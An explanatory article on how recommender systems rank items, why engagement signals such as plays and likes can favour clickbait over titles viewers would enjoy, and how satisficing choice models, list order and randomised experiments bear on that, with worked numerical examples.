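# Recommender systems, clickbait and long-term enjoyment

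## How a recommender decides what to show

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user from a catalogue too large to browse. The items can be films, songs, news stories, products or other people's posts. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) reports that such software influenced about 80% of the hours Netflix members streamed in 2015, with search accounting for the rest. The order of titles mattered to the company because a typical member lost interest after 60 to 90 seconds of choosing, having looked over 10 to 20 titles, perhaps three of them in detail. Members were therefore unlikely to see a film placed further down that evening.

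The earliest recommenders relied on users' stated opinions. GroupLens, built in the mid-1990s for the Usenet discussion boards, collected ratings that users gave with a single keystroke, then used the ratings of similar users to predict what each user would rate highly. Netflix used star ratings in much the same way when it sent out DVDs by post. But most people did not rate what they read or watched. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop on recommenders, describes how designers turned to behaviour they could record without asking. By the mid-2000s, Google News was choosing stories based on each reader's click history. Today's systems combine dozens of such signals.

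### From catalogue to screen

Most large recommenders choose what to show in stages. A fast, rough method cuts the catalogue down to some hundreds or thousands of candidates, and slower, more accurate models then rank only those. In Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025), Instagram's engineers call the stages sourcing (or retrieval), early-stage ranking and late-stage ranking. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, describes the same stages.

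X, formerly Twitter, has published more about how its recommender works than its rivals have, so its "For You" feed is the best example. According to the description that accompanied its May 2026 code release, X draws candidate posts from two sources. One is a store of recent posts by accounts the user follows. The other is a search across everyone's posts, which converts the user's history and each post into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and fetches the posts whose embeddings align best with the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked accounts and posts containing muted words.

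X's model then estimates the probability that the user will take each of 15 actions on each surviving post. Most are welcome actions, such as liking, replying, reposting or watching the video, but a few are signs of annoyance, such as muting the author or reporting the post. The model is a transformer, the type of neural network used in chatbots, and its main input is what the user has liked, replied to and shared before. It scores each post independently of the others. X then sorts the posts by score, keeps the top of the list and runs a last check for spam and violent material.

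Facebook's Feed works the same way but with more models. According to Meta, the system gathers the available posts, computes thousands of signals about them, and feeds those signals to over 100 prediction models. These models estimate such things as whether the user will comment, share, or spend time on a post instead of scrolling past. The system combines the predictions into one relevance score per post and ranks the posts by score, before mixing in recommended content and advertisements. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* lists some newer inputs, including a language model's rating of how informative a post is.

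Netflix has been testing a different design. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranker that uses a large language model to read a member's viewing history as text, then scores the entire catalogue in one pass. This removes the need for a separate narrowing step when the catalogue is small enough. Netflix still trains the ranker on members' behaviour, using long plays and strong explicit feedback, such as a thumbs-up, as examples of success.

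Cunningham (2023) argues in *Ranking by Engagement* that the predictions are often simple. The best guide to whether a user will click on an item is frequently how often that user has clicked on similar items and how often other people have clicked on this one. Elaborate models help most when there is little click history.

### The weighted sum

A list needs one number per item, and the models have produced many. The usual solution is to multiply each predicted probability by a weight and add up the results:

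score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here each p is the predicted probability of one action and each w is the weight the platform gives that action. Suppose a streaming service has three titles left to rank for one viewer. *The Buried Secret* is a mystery with a lurid poster, *Harbour Lights* is a quiet comedy, and *A History of Salt* is a documentary with an unpromising name. The service predicts the chance that a viewer who looks at a title will play it, like it, or mark it "not interested". A play has weight 1, a like 2 and a "not interested" −5. *The Buried Secret* scores 1 × 0.60 + 2 × 0.06 − 5 × 0.02 = 0.62.

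| Title | Play | Like | Not interested | Score (like weight 2) | Score (like weight 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Buried Secret* | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| *Harbour Lights* | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| *A History of Salt* | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.002 | 0.35 | 0.59 |

With the original weights, the mystery ranks first. If the platform raises the weight of a like from 2 to 5, the comedy overtakes it, even though the predictions about the viewer haven't changed. The viewer's later behaviour can prove those predictions right or wrong, but the platform chooses the weights by deciding what counts as success.

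Assuming viewers only like titles they have played, 40% of those who play the documentary, *A History of Salt*, like it, compared with 25% for the comedy and 10% for the mystery. But giving likes more weight will never move the documentary to first place, because so few viewers play it that its overall chance of a like is lower than the comedy's.

When Twitter released its code in 2023, it became the first major social platform to publish its formula, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed out. A reply then had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5, according to Li and Gao's *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). X added the current weights to its newer code in August 2026, as Slashdot reported in *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, and Li and Gao report that the reply weight had fallen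 to 5. A blogger's walk-through of the August code, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, also gives 5 for a reply. It lists about sixty predictions in all, with weights of 0.5 for a like, 20 for copying the link and −234 for reporting the post.

Each weight multiplies the chance that this viewer will take an action, not the number of people who already have. People who concluded from that last number that one report cancels 468 likes misread the formula. Reports are very rare, so their weight has to be huge to have much effect. A 10% chance that the viewer will like a post adds 0.05 to its score, and a 0.02% chance that they will report it subtracts almost as much.

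X also adjusts the scores after adding them up. In the blogger's reading, posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score, while an author's second post keeps 62.5% and the third 43.75%, so that no single author fills the feed. X narrows a few thousand candidates to 50 and shows 35 of them.

Because the score is a simple sum, any action can make up for the lack of any other at a fixed rate, so a post that will collect many quick likes can outrank one that people would stop to answer. Li and Gao call this engagement fungibility. They simulated the 2023 algorithm using posts about the 2024 US election, and tried 2,083 sets of weights to see whether any would narrow the advantage that the sum gives to posts linking to unreliable sources. About three quarters of the sets widened it. A rule that cut a post's whole score if the model predicted few replies or quotes worked better.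 This suggests that adjusting weights is less effective than it looks, although the simulation measured the credibility of sources and not how much anyone enjoyed the feed.

X's published code is limited evidence of how its live system works. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined X's older repository, including its 2025 update, and found 13 places where running code depends on a model, list or setting that X had left out. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. The August release fills some of this gap for the newer system, but outsiders still cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes.

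### Engagement, enjoyment and retention

Everything in the weighted sum is a form of engagement, meaning behaviour on an item that the system can record within seconds, such as a click, a play, a like or minutes watched. Engagement is easy to collect for every user and every item because people produce it just by using the service.

Enjoyment, written v, is how good the user finds an item once they have consumed it, compared with what they would otherwise have done. It is negative if the user would have been better off without the item. In the example, the mystery has an enjoyment of −1, the comedy 4 and the documentary 6, on an arbitrary scale. The service records none of these numbers, but it can ask users how much they enjoyed an item, as the large platforms do. YouTube surveys users about videos they have watched, to learn about "satisfaction, not just watch time", and Meta asks whether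 a post was worth the user's time. Many users don't answer, though, and those who do differ from those who don't. Even an honest rating leaves out how good the alternative would have been.

Retention is whether users keep coming back or keep subscribing, measured over days to months. A company can count it exactly, but only after waiting. It is also hard to trace to any one recommendation, because someone who cancels in March may have watched forty titles since January. Cunningham notes that platforms can never directly observe a single item's effect on retention and have to infer it from experiments. Li and colleagues, at Netflix, call the true long-term measures noisy and delayed.

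Platforms optimise a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. Early news recommenders used clicks as a proxy for a story's value to the reader, and YouTube later switched its proxy from clicks to watch time. Few companies would say that engagement is their ultimate goal. YouTube tells creators that its system has two goals, to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction. Cunningham thinks that executives care most about retention and would give up a good deal of engagement to get it, while teams receive engagement targets mainly because engagement is easier to measure.

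### The A/B test

Platforms run A/B tests to find out whether a new ranking is better than the old one. An A/B test assigns users at random to two versions of a system and compares the results. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be explained by chance must come from the versions themselves. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt describe Netflix's tests as lasting two to six months, often with five to ten variants at once. Netflix compared how much members used the changed part of the product, how many hours they streamed overall, and how many kept their subscription. Increases in use of the changed part were common but often didn't raise overall streaming or retention, for instance because members had moved their viewing from one row of the page to another.

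Changes in retention are the hardest of these to detect. If about half the members in a test stayed subscribed, Netflix needed roughly 2 million people in each group to notice a difference of 0.1 percentage points. With n people per group and a true rate of one half, chance alone typically produces a difference of √(2 × 0.25 / n) between two identical groups, which is 0.05 points when n is 2 million. A real effect has to be about twice that size to stand out. A new ranking might change the share of people who play something by one point, and detecting that would take only 20,000 people per group. Effects on long-term measures remain small. In a recent test, Netflix gave the GenRec ranker about 10% of its traffic for four weeks, and its core metric rose by 0.006%, which was still statistically significant at Netflix's size.

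Data from more users makes a measurement more precise, but it does not help when it is unclear whether the number should go up or down. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt give the example of how long a Netflix member takes to start watching a first title. A shorter time could mean that the system is offering better choices. But a more accurate picture or description might lead members to skip titles they would otherwise have started, so that they take longer to choose and enjoy what they watch more.

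### A play as evidence

*Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Meta tested its signals by asking randomly chosen users, in the middle of their video feeds, how well a video matched their interests. The company's earlier rules for identifying users' true interests had a precision of 48.3%, so more than half of the matches were wrong by the users' own account. Matching someone's interests is narrower than enjoyment, but the result shows how much a platform can misjudge its users even with a very detailed record of what they do.

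When a user plays an item, it shows that the item looked worth playing, but the user may not have found it worthwhile. This difference hardly matters for jokes and pictures. Cunningham points out that people can judge these more or less on sight, so whatever draws them in also pleases them. But users can't judge most of the quality of a film, a long video or a news story until they have spent time on it, which leaves room for clickbait, items that look much better than they turn out to be. Cunningham compares this to selling apples by their looks alone, which would fill the shops with handsome, bland apples.

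In the three-title example, ranking by predicted plays puts the mystery first and the documentary last, the reverse of how much the viewer would enjoy them. If those two enjoyment values were swapped, making the mystery worth 6 and the documentary −1, the same ranking would serve the viewer well, even though the record of plays would be identical.

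## The user who plays the first title that looks good enough

Whether ranking by plays serves viewers depends on how they decide what to play. In one simple account, a viewer looks down the list from the top, guessing from each title's name, image and description how much they would enjoy it. They play the first title they expect to enjoy enough. If there is none, they leave and do something else. We call this viewer an enjoyment satisficer.

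How enjoyable a title looks before anyone plays it is its appeal, s. The "good enough" level is the viewer's threshold, T. The same viewer may pass over a title on Monday and play it on Thursday, so the model adds a random error, ε, to the appeal at each look. The acceptance probability, a, is the chance that the total reaches the threshold:

a = P(s + ε ≥ T) = Φ(s − T)

The second form assumes the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and Φ(x) is the share of that curve below x. When a title's appeal equals the threshold, a viewer who looks at it plays it half the time. One unit more appeal raises that to 84%, and one unit less lowers it to 16%.

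The formula does not include enjoyment, v, because the viewer discovers it only by watching. Two titles with the same appeal therefore have the same acceptance probability, even if the viewer would enjoy one much more than the other. The model also has only one scale of enjoyment for each viewer, so it leaves out people whose impulses conflict with their considered preferences.

### Documentary A, clickbait B and comedy C

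Another viewer has a threshold of 2 and sees a new list of three titles. The threshold is above zero because this viewer won't play a title that is only slightly better than switching off.

| Title | Appeal (s) | Acceptance probability (a) | Enjoyment (v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a documentary | 1.48 | 0.3 | +4 |
| B, a clickbait video | 2.25 | 0.6 | −1 |
| C, a comedy | 1.75 | 0.4 | +2 |

The comedy is about as good as it looks. The documentary is much better than it looks, and the clickbait much worse.

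Suppose the list shows the documentary (A), the clickbait (B) and the comedy (C) in that order, and the viewer always reads on after rejecting a title. They play the documentary on 30% of evenings. On the other 70% they reach the clickbait and play it 60% of the time, which is 42% of all evenings. On the remaining 28% they consider the comedy, and they play it on 11.2% of all evenings and leave with nothing on 16.8%. The clickbait gets the most plays even though it is second on the list, but a different order would divide the plays differently.

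Real users often give up before the end of the list. In *Thompson Sampling for a Fatigue-aware Online Recommendation System*, Wang and Tulabandhula (2019) model a user who, after each rejected item, has a fixed chance of abandoning the platform and otherwise looks at the next item. They trace the model's basic form to the 2008 cascade model, in which people read search results from the top and click on the first attractive one.

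### Satisficing and choice from lists

The enjoyment satisficer is based on an idea that the economist Herbert Simon proposed in 1955. Simon argued that people who can't work out the best choice sort options into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and take a satisfactory one. He called this satisficing. In his account, people examine options one at a time, so their choice can depend on which options they see first. Standard economic theory couldn't represent this effect, because it describes choice from a set, which has no order.

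Rubinstein and Salant developed a theory of choice from lists in 2006. Yang and Dimitrov (2016), in *The Complexity of Shelflisting*, use it to describe shoppers at a shelf. A rational shopper buys their favourite product wherever it stands. A satisficing shopper has a threshold product in mind and buys the first product they meet that is at least as good. Yang and Dimitrov prove that if all the shoppers satisfice and start from the same end, a shop can earn the most by lining up its products from most to least profitable from that end, without knowing the shoppers' tastes.

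Unlike a shelf, a social media feed may never end, and a satisficer who found nothing acceptable on an endless feed would scroll for ever. In *Decisions over Sequences*, Bhardwaj and Chatterjee (2026) therefore give the chooser a limit on attention as well as a threshold. If none of the first k items is good enough, the chooser takes the best of those k, whereas the enjoyment satisficer leaves. They also prove that if the catalogue is finite and a person always stops eventually, whatever the feed contains, there must be a fixed number of items beyond which that person never looks. This isn't obvious, because the stopping point can vary from feed to feed.

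Bhardwaj and Chatterjee describe a second rule, threshold-based stopping, using films as an example. A viewer hears recommendations from friends and websites, and each mention of a film adds to its total, with some genres counting for more than others. The viewer watches the first film whose total reaches the threshold. Under this rule, a platform could get a title played by showing it repeatedly, whereas the enjoyment satisficer judges the title afresh each time.

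### Where the threshold comes from

Settling for good enough can be the best policy if looking takes effort. Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, work out the ideal threshold for someone who pays a cost κ for each period spent examining an option, where each period has a probability q of revealing what the option is worth. If F is the distribution of values among the options, the searcher should stop on finding one worth at least R, where

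∫ (z − R) dF(z) = κ / q, with the integral running from R upwards.

The left side is the expected gain from examining one more option when you already hold one worth R. The right side is the expected loss from the time and effort of examining it. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and one look always reveals the value, the expected gain is (10 − R)²/20. R is then 8 if the loss per look is 0.2, and 6 if it is 0.8. A viewer who is short of time, or too tired to read descriptions, loses more per look and should therefore accept a lower value.

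Better alternatives, by contrast, have the same effect as raising the threshold. Enjoyment is measured as the gain over what the viewer would otherwise have done, so a good book on the bedside table lowers the appeal of every title on the list.

The effect of past disappointments is harder to predict. A viewer who has learned to distrust lurid thumbnails will see less appeal in the next one. But if they conclude that the whole catalogue is poor, then by the formula they should settle for less. R drops from 8 to 6.2 if values run only from 0 to 8 and the cost is 0.2.

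Being choosier offers little protection from clickbait. If the threshold in the three-title example rises from 2 to 2.5, the acceptance probabilities fall to 0.15 for the documentary, 0.40 for the clickbait and 0.23 for the comedy. The viewer is less likely to accept each title they look at, but the clickbait's advantage over the documentary grows from 2 to 1 to about 2.6 to 1, because appeal matters more at a higher threshold and the clickbait has the most.

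So far, all options have looked alike before the searcher examines them. Weitzman's 1979 rule, which Bhardwaj and Chatterjee name as the benchmark for ideal search, covers options that differ from the start. Each option has its own search cost and range of possible values, and so its own R. The searcher examines the option with the highest R first and stops once the best value found exceeds the R of every remaining option. If two options have the same average value and search cost, the more uncertain one has the higher R, because the searcher can discard it if it turns out badly.

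In Weitzman's model, a searcher learns what an option is worth before choosing it. Reading a title and description doesn't tell a viewer that much, though watching the first ten minutes comes closer. If viewers treat those minutes as part of the search, some of the plays a platform records come from people who are still deciding what to watch.

### A viewer who compares everything

A more thorough viewer reads the whole list and takes what looks best. Economists usually describe such choices with the logit model, in which the probability of choosing option i is

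P(i) = e^(uᵢ) / (e^(u₁) + e^(u₂) + … + e^(uₙ))

Here u is an option's utility, the measurable part of how much the person values it. The formula allows for random variation in taste, on the assumption that this variation is independent across options and follows the same distribution for each.

Coba, Zanker and colleagues used the logit model in *Decision Making of Maximizers and Satisficers Based on Collaborative Explanations* (2018) to find out which features of a ratings summary attract people. They asked 182 people to choose 16 times between two hotels, knowing only how other guests had rated them. An average rating of 4.3 instead of 3.7 added 1.18 to a hotel's utility. That gives odds of e^1.18, or about 3.3 to 1, so people would pick the higher-rated of two otherwise identical summaries about 76% of the time. Having 70 ratings instead of 20 added 0.89.

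If each title's utility in the three-title example is its appeal, and leaving has a utility of 0, the logit viewer plays the documentary on 21% of evenings, the clickbait on 46% and the comedy on 28%, and leaves on 5%. Comparing all the options doesn't protect them from the clickbait, because they can only compare how the titles look. If they could see the true enjoyment values, then under the same formula they would play the documentary on 86% of evenings and the clickbait on less than 1%.

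### Telling the models apart

Records of people's final choices are not enough to test for satisficing, according to lecture slides from Columbia University. If people always look at the options in the same order, a satisficer makes the same choices as someone maximising a fixed set of preferences. If the order can change between choices, satisficing can explain any choice, since the chosen option might have been the first one seen and every option might have been good enough. A recommender's records are more useful than a shop's receipts because the platform sets the order and can randomise it.

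Records of what people looked at are better still. *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data* (Dean, 2017) sets out two predictions. A satisficer takes the last option they examined, unless they have run out of options, and they are more likely to have stopped looking if the options they have seen are better. Neither prediction holds for someone who decides in advance to look at, say, five options and then picks the best.

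| What to observe | Satisficer | Viewer who compares the whole list | Viewer who looks at a fixed number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which title they play | The last one they looked at | Any title on the list | Any title they looked at |
| What they do after seeing a very appealing title | Stop | Read on | Read on until they reach the number |
| What happens to the other titles' plays when the list gains one at the bottom | No change | All fall | No change, unless the new title is within the number |

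The last test doesn't require a record of what people looked at. Suppose the platform adds a second comedy, identical to C, at the bottom of the three-title list. The satisficer still plays A, B and C exactly as often as before, and plays the new comedy only on evenings when they would otherwise have left. For the logit viewer, plays of the documentary fall from 21% to 17%, and plays of the clickbait fall from 46% to 36%.

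Costly search is harder to distinguish from satisficing because both involve a threshold, but they differ in what can change it. In Caplin and colleagues' formula, the threshold depends on the search cost and the spread of values, but not on the length of the list. A satisficer following a rule of thumb could have a threshold that changes with the length of the list.

### What people do in the laboratory

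Caplin and colleagues tested this with a task that had a correct answer. They asked New York University students to choose among 10, 20 or 40 sums of money, each written in words as a string of three or seven additions and subtractions. The students could take as long as they liked and kept the money from two rounds drawn at random. They missed the largest sum 38% of the time, and their choices were worth an average of $3.12 less than the largest sum. With 40 options and seven operations, they missed it 65% of the time.

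To see how this happened, the researchers gave 76 students a version in which they could change their selection at any moment over two minutes. Only the selection at a randomly chosen moment counted, so students had a reason to always select the largest sum they had found so far. Someone who works through the options one at a time should switch only to a larger sum. Almost 70% of the students followed this pattern in more than nine selections out of ten, and 68 of the 76 fitted it clearly better than random switching would.

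The researchers then estimated the students' thresholds, using the same bell-curve formula that gives the acceptance probability above.

| Number of options | Threshold, three operations | Threshold, seven operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

A fixed threshold correctly described about 86% of decisions to stop or continue when the sums were easy and 78% when they were hard, compared with 50% for a coin toss. It fit some students very badly, but the alternatives did worse. If students had searched for a set time, those who found a large sum early would have kept going, but they stopped quickly. Caplin and colleagues also tried a model in which students looked at everything and made arithmetic mistakes. The mistakes had to be implausibly large, and even then the model predicted better choices from the long, difficult lists than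 the students made.

The thresholds fell when the sums were harder, as search theory predicts, but they also rose with the length of the list, which the theory does not predict. Perhaps students judged "good enough" by what they thought a list of that length ought to contain. The thresholds also did not fall during the two-minute rounds, although further searching was less and less likely to be worthwhile. Caplin and colleagues conclude that the students may have been satisficing in Simon's original sense, using a rule of thumb that works tolerably in many settings rather than fine-tuning their search to each one.

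*Real-Time Search in the Laboratory and the Market* (Brown, Flinn and Schotter, 2011) starts from strong evidence that the lowest wage a job-seeker will accept falls as the search goes on. Viewers may likewise become less choosy as they scroll, but this is an open question.

The students could work out exactly what a sum was worth before choosing it. The experiment is therefore good evidence about when people stop looking, but it can't show how they behave when options are worth less than they appear.

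Evidence from online shopping points the other way. De los Santos, Hortacsu and Wildenbeest (2012), in *Testing Models of Consumer Search Using Data on Web Browsing*, found that shoppers often went back to a seller they had already visited, and that the prices they saw did not affect whether they kept searching. A model in which shoppers decide in advance how many sellers to check fit their behavior better. Dean reports the same pattern among book buyers, apparently from the same data, but warns that the data have little power to distinguish the models. Finding something to watch is also a different problem, because these shoppers had already picked a book and were comparing prices across a handful of shops. In that situation, deciding in advance to check two or three shops is quite sensible.

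### Maximisers and satisficers with a recommender

Psychologists use questionnaires to divide people into maximisers, who want the best option, and satisficers, who are content with a good one. Maximisers generally take longer to decide and regret their choices more. In *Investigating the Decision-Making Behavior of Maximizers and Satisficers*, Jugovac, Nunes and Jannach (2018) tested whether this holds when a recommender has already ranked the options. Their 90 participants each chose three hotels for fictitious travellers from a list that began with ten recommendations and could extend to 40.

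The two groups did not differ significantly on any measure of behaviour. Satisficers took 5.6 minutes on average and maximisers 4.9. Both groups chose hotels around sixth on the list on average, and roughly a quarter of all participants chose the first one. In at least half of the tasks, participants did not ask for more than the original ten hotels.

Jugovac and colleagues suggest that maximisers trusted the ranking and assumed that no better hotel was further down the list. If so, a recommender can make nearly everyone act like a satisficer. The study only weakly supports this because it was small, nobody had to stay in the hotels, and the researchers couldn't track which ones participants looked at. The typical participant opened detail pages four times and chose the hotel in fourth place. A satisficer checking each hotel in turn would do this, but so would someone who compared four hotels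 and preferred the last.

Coba and colleagues did find that the groups differed in what appealed to them. A large number of ratings added 1.04 to a hotel's utility for satisficers and 0.72 for maximisers. Coba and colleagues suspect that earlier studies of recommenders found little because they used one overall score for maximising, which combines high standards, difficulty in deciding and the habit of looking for alternatives. A person can have high standards and still take the first option that meets them.

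People also vary in how easily they are pleased. *Easy to Please* (Schaffer, O'Donovan and Höllerer, 2018) measured this by asking each of 526 people about ten randomly picked films before they had chosen any for themselves. Someone who likes the sound of most random films will accept almost anything near the top of a list, so we learn little about the ranking from what they play.

### Why the choice model matters in simulations

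Researchers often test recommenders on simulated users and have to assume a rule for how those users choose. In *From Monolith to Mosaic*, Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025) checked how much the rule matters. They used the film ratings of 2,461 real people to simulate two years of monthly recommendations, with five algorithms and 14 choice rules. Some simulated users took the top two films, some chose at random, and others favoured films higher in the list to varying degrees. They then compared the mix of genres in each simulated history with what the real person had watched, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

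With one common algorithm, changing only the choice rule moved the average match from 0.842 to 0.871. Changing the algorithm while keeping the most successful choice rule moved it only from 0.864 to 0.873, even though one algorithm recommended films at random. On this measure, the assumption about how people choose mattered more than the recommender, which the simulation was meant to test.

The most successful rule made each position about a quarter as likely to be chosen as the one above it. A satisficer who accepted each film with a probability of about 0.75 would produce the same pattern, but this rule was the best fit for at most 26% of people. Giving each person their best-fitting rule improved the match for three of the four algorithms tested, but only slightly, from 0.873 to 0.878 in the best case. Part of that gain came from the method itself, because Ungruh and colleagues picked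 each person's rule using the same two years of viewing they then tried to reproduce.

None of the 14 rules lets a film's appeal differ from its quality. A simulated user who always picks the top two films will watch clickbait if the algorithm ranks it that high, but a better thumbnail will never make them choose it.

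## How list order changes what people play

A viewer can play only the titles they get as far as looking at. For an enjoyment satisficer, who takes the first title that looks good enough, reaching the third title means rejecting the first two and not giving up after either. The continuation probability, γ, is the chance that someone who has just rejected a title looks at the next one instead of leaving. A title with acceptance probability a therefore passes the viewer on to the next with probability γ(1 − a). The play probability of the title in position k is its own acceptance probability times one such factor for every title above it:

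P(k) = aₖ × γ(1 − a₁) × γ(1 − a₂) × … × γ(1 − aₖ₋₁)

If the service sorts the earlier list of documentary A (a = 0.3, v = 4), clickbait B (a = 0.6, v = −1) and comedy C (a = 0.4, v = 2) by appeal, the order is B, C, A. With γ = 0.7, the viewer plays the clickbait on 60% of visits and reaches the comedy on 0.7 × 0.4 = 28%. They play the comedy on 40% of those visits, or 11.2% of the total. They reach the documentary on 11.8% of visits and play it on 3.5% of all visits. The average enjoyment per visit is the sum of each title's play probability multiplied by its enjoyment.

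| Order | Plays of A | Plays of B | Plays of C | Plays per visit | Enjoyment per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, A | 0.035 | 0.600 | 0.112 | 0.747 | −0.23 |
| A, C, B | 0.300 | 0.123 | 0.196 | 0.619 | +1.47 |
| A, C | 0.300 | none | 0.196 | 0.496 | +1.59 |

Ordering the list by appeal gets the most plays but leaves the viewer slightly worse off than not opening the app. Putting the documentary first loses about one play in six but moves average enjoyment from slightly negative to clearly positive. Removing the clickbait loses more plays and adds a little more enjoyment, because each of those plays left the viewer worse off.

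Impatience causes the difference in total plays. If γ is 1, the viewer always reads on and leaves without playing anything only if they reject all three titles. The chance of that is 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.168 in any order, so both three-title lists get 0.832 plays per visit. *Online Learning to Rank in Stochastic Click Models* (2017) gives the general result that, for a user who never gives up, every ordering of the same items earns the same number of clicks. The order then affects only which title the viewer plays, but that still matters a good deal, because enjoyment per visit is 0.01 with the clickbait first and 1.51 with the documentary first.

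### The order that gives the most enjoyment

With three titles one can try all six orders, but a catalogue needs a rule. The way to find it is to take two neighbours in a list, i and j, and ask when swapping them helps. Write k for γ(1 − a), the chance that a title passes the viewer on. Given that the viewer has reached the pair, the expected enjoyment from it is

aᵢvᵢ + kᵢaⱼvⱼ if i comes first, and aⱼvⱼ + kⱼaᵢvᵢ if j comes first.

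The swap makes no difference to anything else. Titles above the pair come earlier, and the viewer reaches the titles below it with probability kᵢkⱼ either way. So i should come first if aᵢvᵢ(1 − kⱼ) is larger than aⱼvⱼ(1 − kᵢ). Dividing both sides by (1 − kᵢ)(1 − kⱼ) puts everything about i on one side and everything about j on the other, which means that each title can have a score of its own:

score = av / (1 − γ(1 − a))

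If a list is not in descending order of this score, swapping some pair of neighbouring titles would improve it, so the sorted list is the best one. In the example, the documentary scores 2.35, the comedy 1.38 and the clickbait −0.83. Titles with negative enjoyment are always at the bottom, where they can only lower the total, so the service should drop them.

When γ is 1, the denominator is just a, which cancels, so the rule becomes sorting by enjoyment alone. A patient viewer will keep going past a dull-looking title, so the service can put the most enjoyable title first however unpromising it looks. With impatient viewers, an unpromising title at the top drives people away before they see the rest. Suppose the catalogue also has a film with an enjoyment of 6 that only 5% of viewers would accept. It goes first when γ is 1, but when γ is 0.7 it scores 0.90 and goes below the comedy.

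Wang and Tulabandhula report a version of this rule, due to Cao and Sun, for cases where a user who gives up may uninstall the app or unsubscribe from a newsletter. It assigns a penalty, c, to losing such a user, and a title is worth showing only if av is more than c(1 − γ)(1 − a). If c is 5 in the example, the documentary still passes the test. The comedy fails, even though it is a good title, because the expected penalty from offering it is greater than its expected value. This version suits notifications better than a home page, where people who leave usually come back.

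YouTube uses almost exactly the enjoyment rule. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe a system that sorts videos by

p(click) / (p(click) + p(abandon)) × lift

where both probabilities apply to a user who is looking at the video. In the notation used here, p(click) is a and p(abandon) is (1 − a)(1 − γ), and their sum works out at 1 − γ(1 − a). Lift is the user's predicted future satisfaction if they click on this video, minus the predicted figure if they abandon the page. That makes it a measurable stand-in for enjoyment, which is also a comparison with what the user would otherwise have done. For the proof, Wu and colleagues point to work on search advertising, where *Sponsored Search Auctions with Markovian Users* (2008) had asked how to order advertisements for people who may stop reading at any point.

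The first version YouTube tested on live traffic multiplied lift by an ordinary predicted click rate. Replacing the click rate with the fraction above raised YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.66%, three times the gain from launching the first version. In another live test, the engineers set the value of abandoning the page to zero, as though users who left would get nothing elsewhere on YouTube. Satisfaction from the page rose by 0.2%, but satisfaction across the platform fell by 0.46%, because the page drew users away from better things they would have found anyway.

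The rule has limits even if the service knows every v. It assumes there is room for the whole list. If the screen has a single slot, the service should show the title with the highest av, which may not have the highest score. The rule also assumes that a title's acceptance probability doesn't depend on the titles above it. *Click Efficiency* (2011), which uses a similar model for advertisements and documents, shows that even simple dependence between items makes the best order intractable to compute.

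### Experiments that shuffle the list

Ordinary usage records can't show how much position matters, because platforms put the most promising items at the top, and those items would get more clicks in any position. To separate the effect of position from the appeal of the items, researchers have to move items around at random.

In *The Power of Rankings*, Ursu (2016) analysed 166,036 hotel searches on Expedia from 2012 and 2013. In about a third of them, Expedia had listed the hotels in random order. Hotels in these random lists got a click about 4.4% of the time on average. Those in the top five were 6.2 percentage points more likely to get a click than those in position 21 or further down. The advantage was 2.7 points for positions 6 to 10, 1.4 points for 11 to 15 and 0.8 points for 16 to 20.

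Once someone had clicked on a hotel, its position made no difference to whether they booked it. The gap between the top five and the bottom of the list was under 0.01 points. But in Expedia's normal ranking, higher hotels also had more bookings per click, as expected when the better hotels are at the top. An analyst with only the normal data would have mistaken some of the effect of hotel quality for an effect of position.

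Ursu also tested why position matters, using the fact that Expedia often reserved the fifth place, and a few others, for an advertisement for an unnamed discount hotel. The advertisement pushed the next hotel down a place without changing its rank among the hotels, and that hotel got fewer clicks. People were apparently put off by the effort of going further down the list, rather than reading the order as a sign of quality. The journal version of *The Power of Rankings* estimates the average cost of moving down one position at $1.92. All this supports a γ below 1, but the data can't be used to estimate γ because Expedia released only searches with at least one click, which leaves out people who looked at a random list and left.

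List order also affects which films people rent. For *Culling the Herd* (2016), Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and colleagues worked with a telecoms company that added a menu of 15 popular films to its video-on-demand service. For 24 weeks the menu alternated irregularly between its true order, based on viewers' likes, and orders with some films swapped at random. Viewers paid between $1.30 and $5.20 a film. Moving a film up one place raised its weekly rentals by about 4%. Being on the menu at all had a much larger effect. Films moved there from the general catalogue had 7.2 times as many rentals from premium subscribers and 2.1 times as many from standard ones.

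The 4% reflects both position and the displayed number of likes, because the company swapped the likes along with the films. Standard subscribers couldn't see the likes, and for them moving a film one place had an effect of only 1.6%. But they had to press a button ten times to reach the menu, so those who got there may have been unusually willing to keep looking.

### Looking and trusting

In the model, position affects only whether a person looks at an item. Once they look, equally appealing items have the same chance of being chosen, whether they are first or tenth in the list. Researchers can check this with eye-tracking studies, which record both where people look and what they choose.

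Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked students' eyes as they used Google to answer ten questions. The students tended to read from the top. When they clicked on the third result, they had already looked at the second 83% of the time and the first 74% of the time. They looked at the top two results almost equally often but clicked much more on the first.

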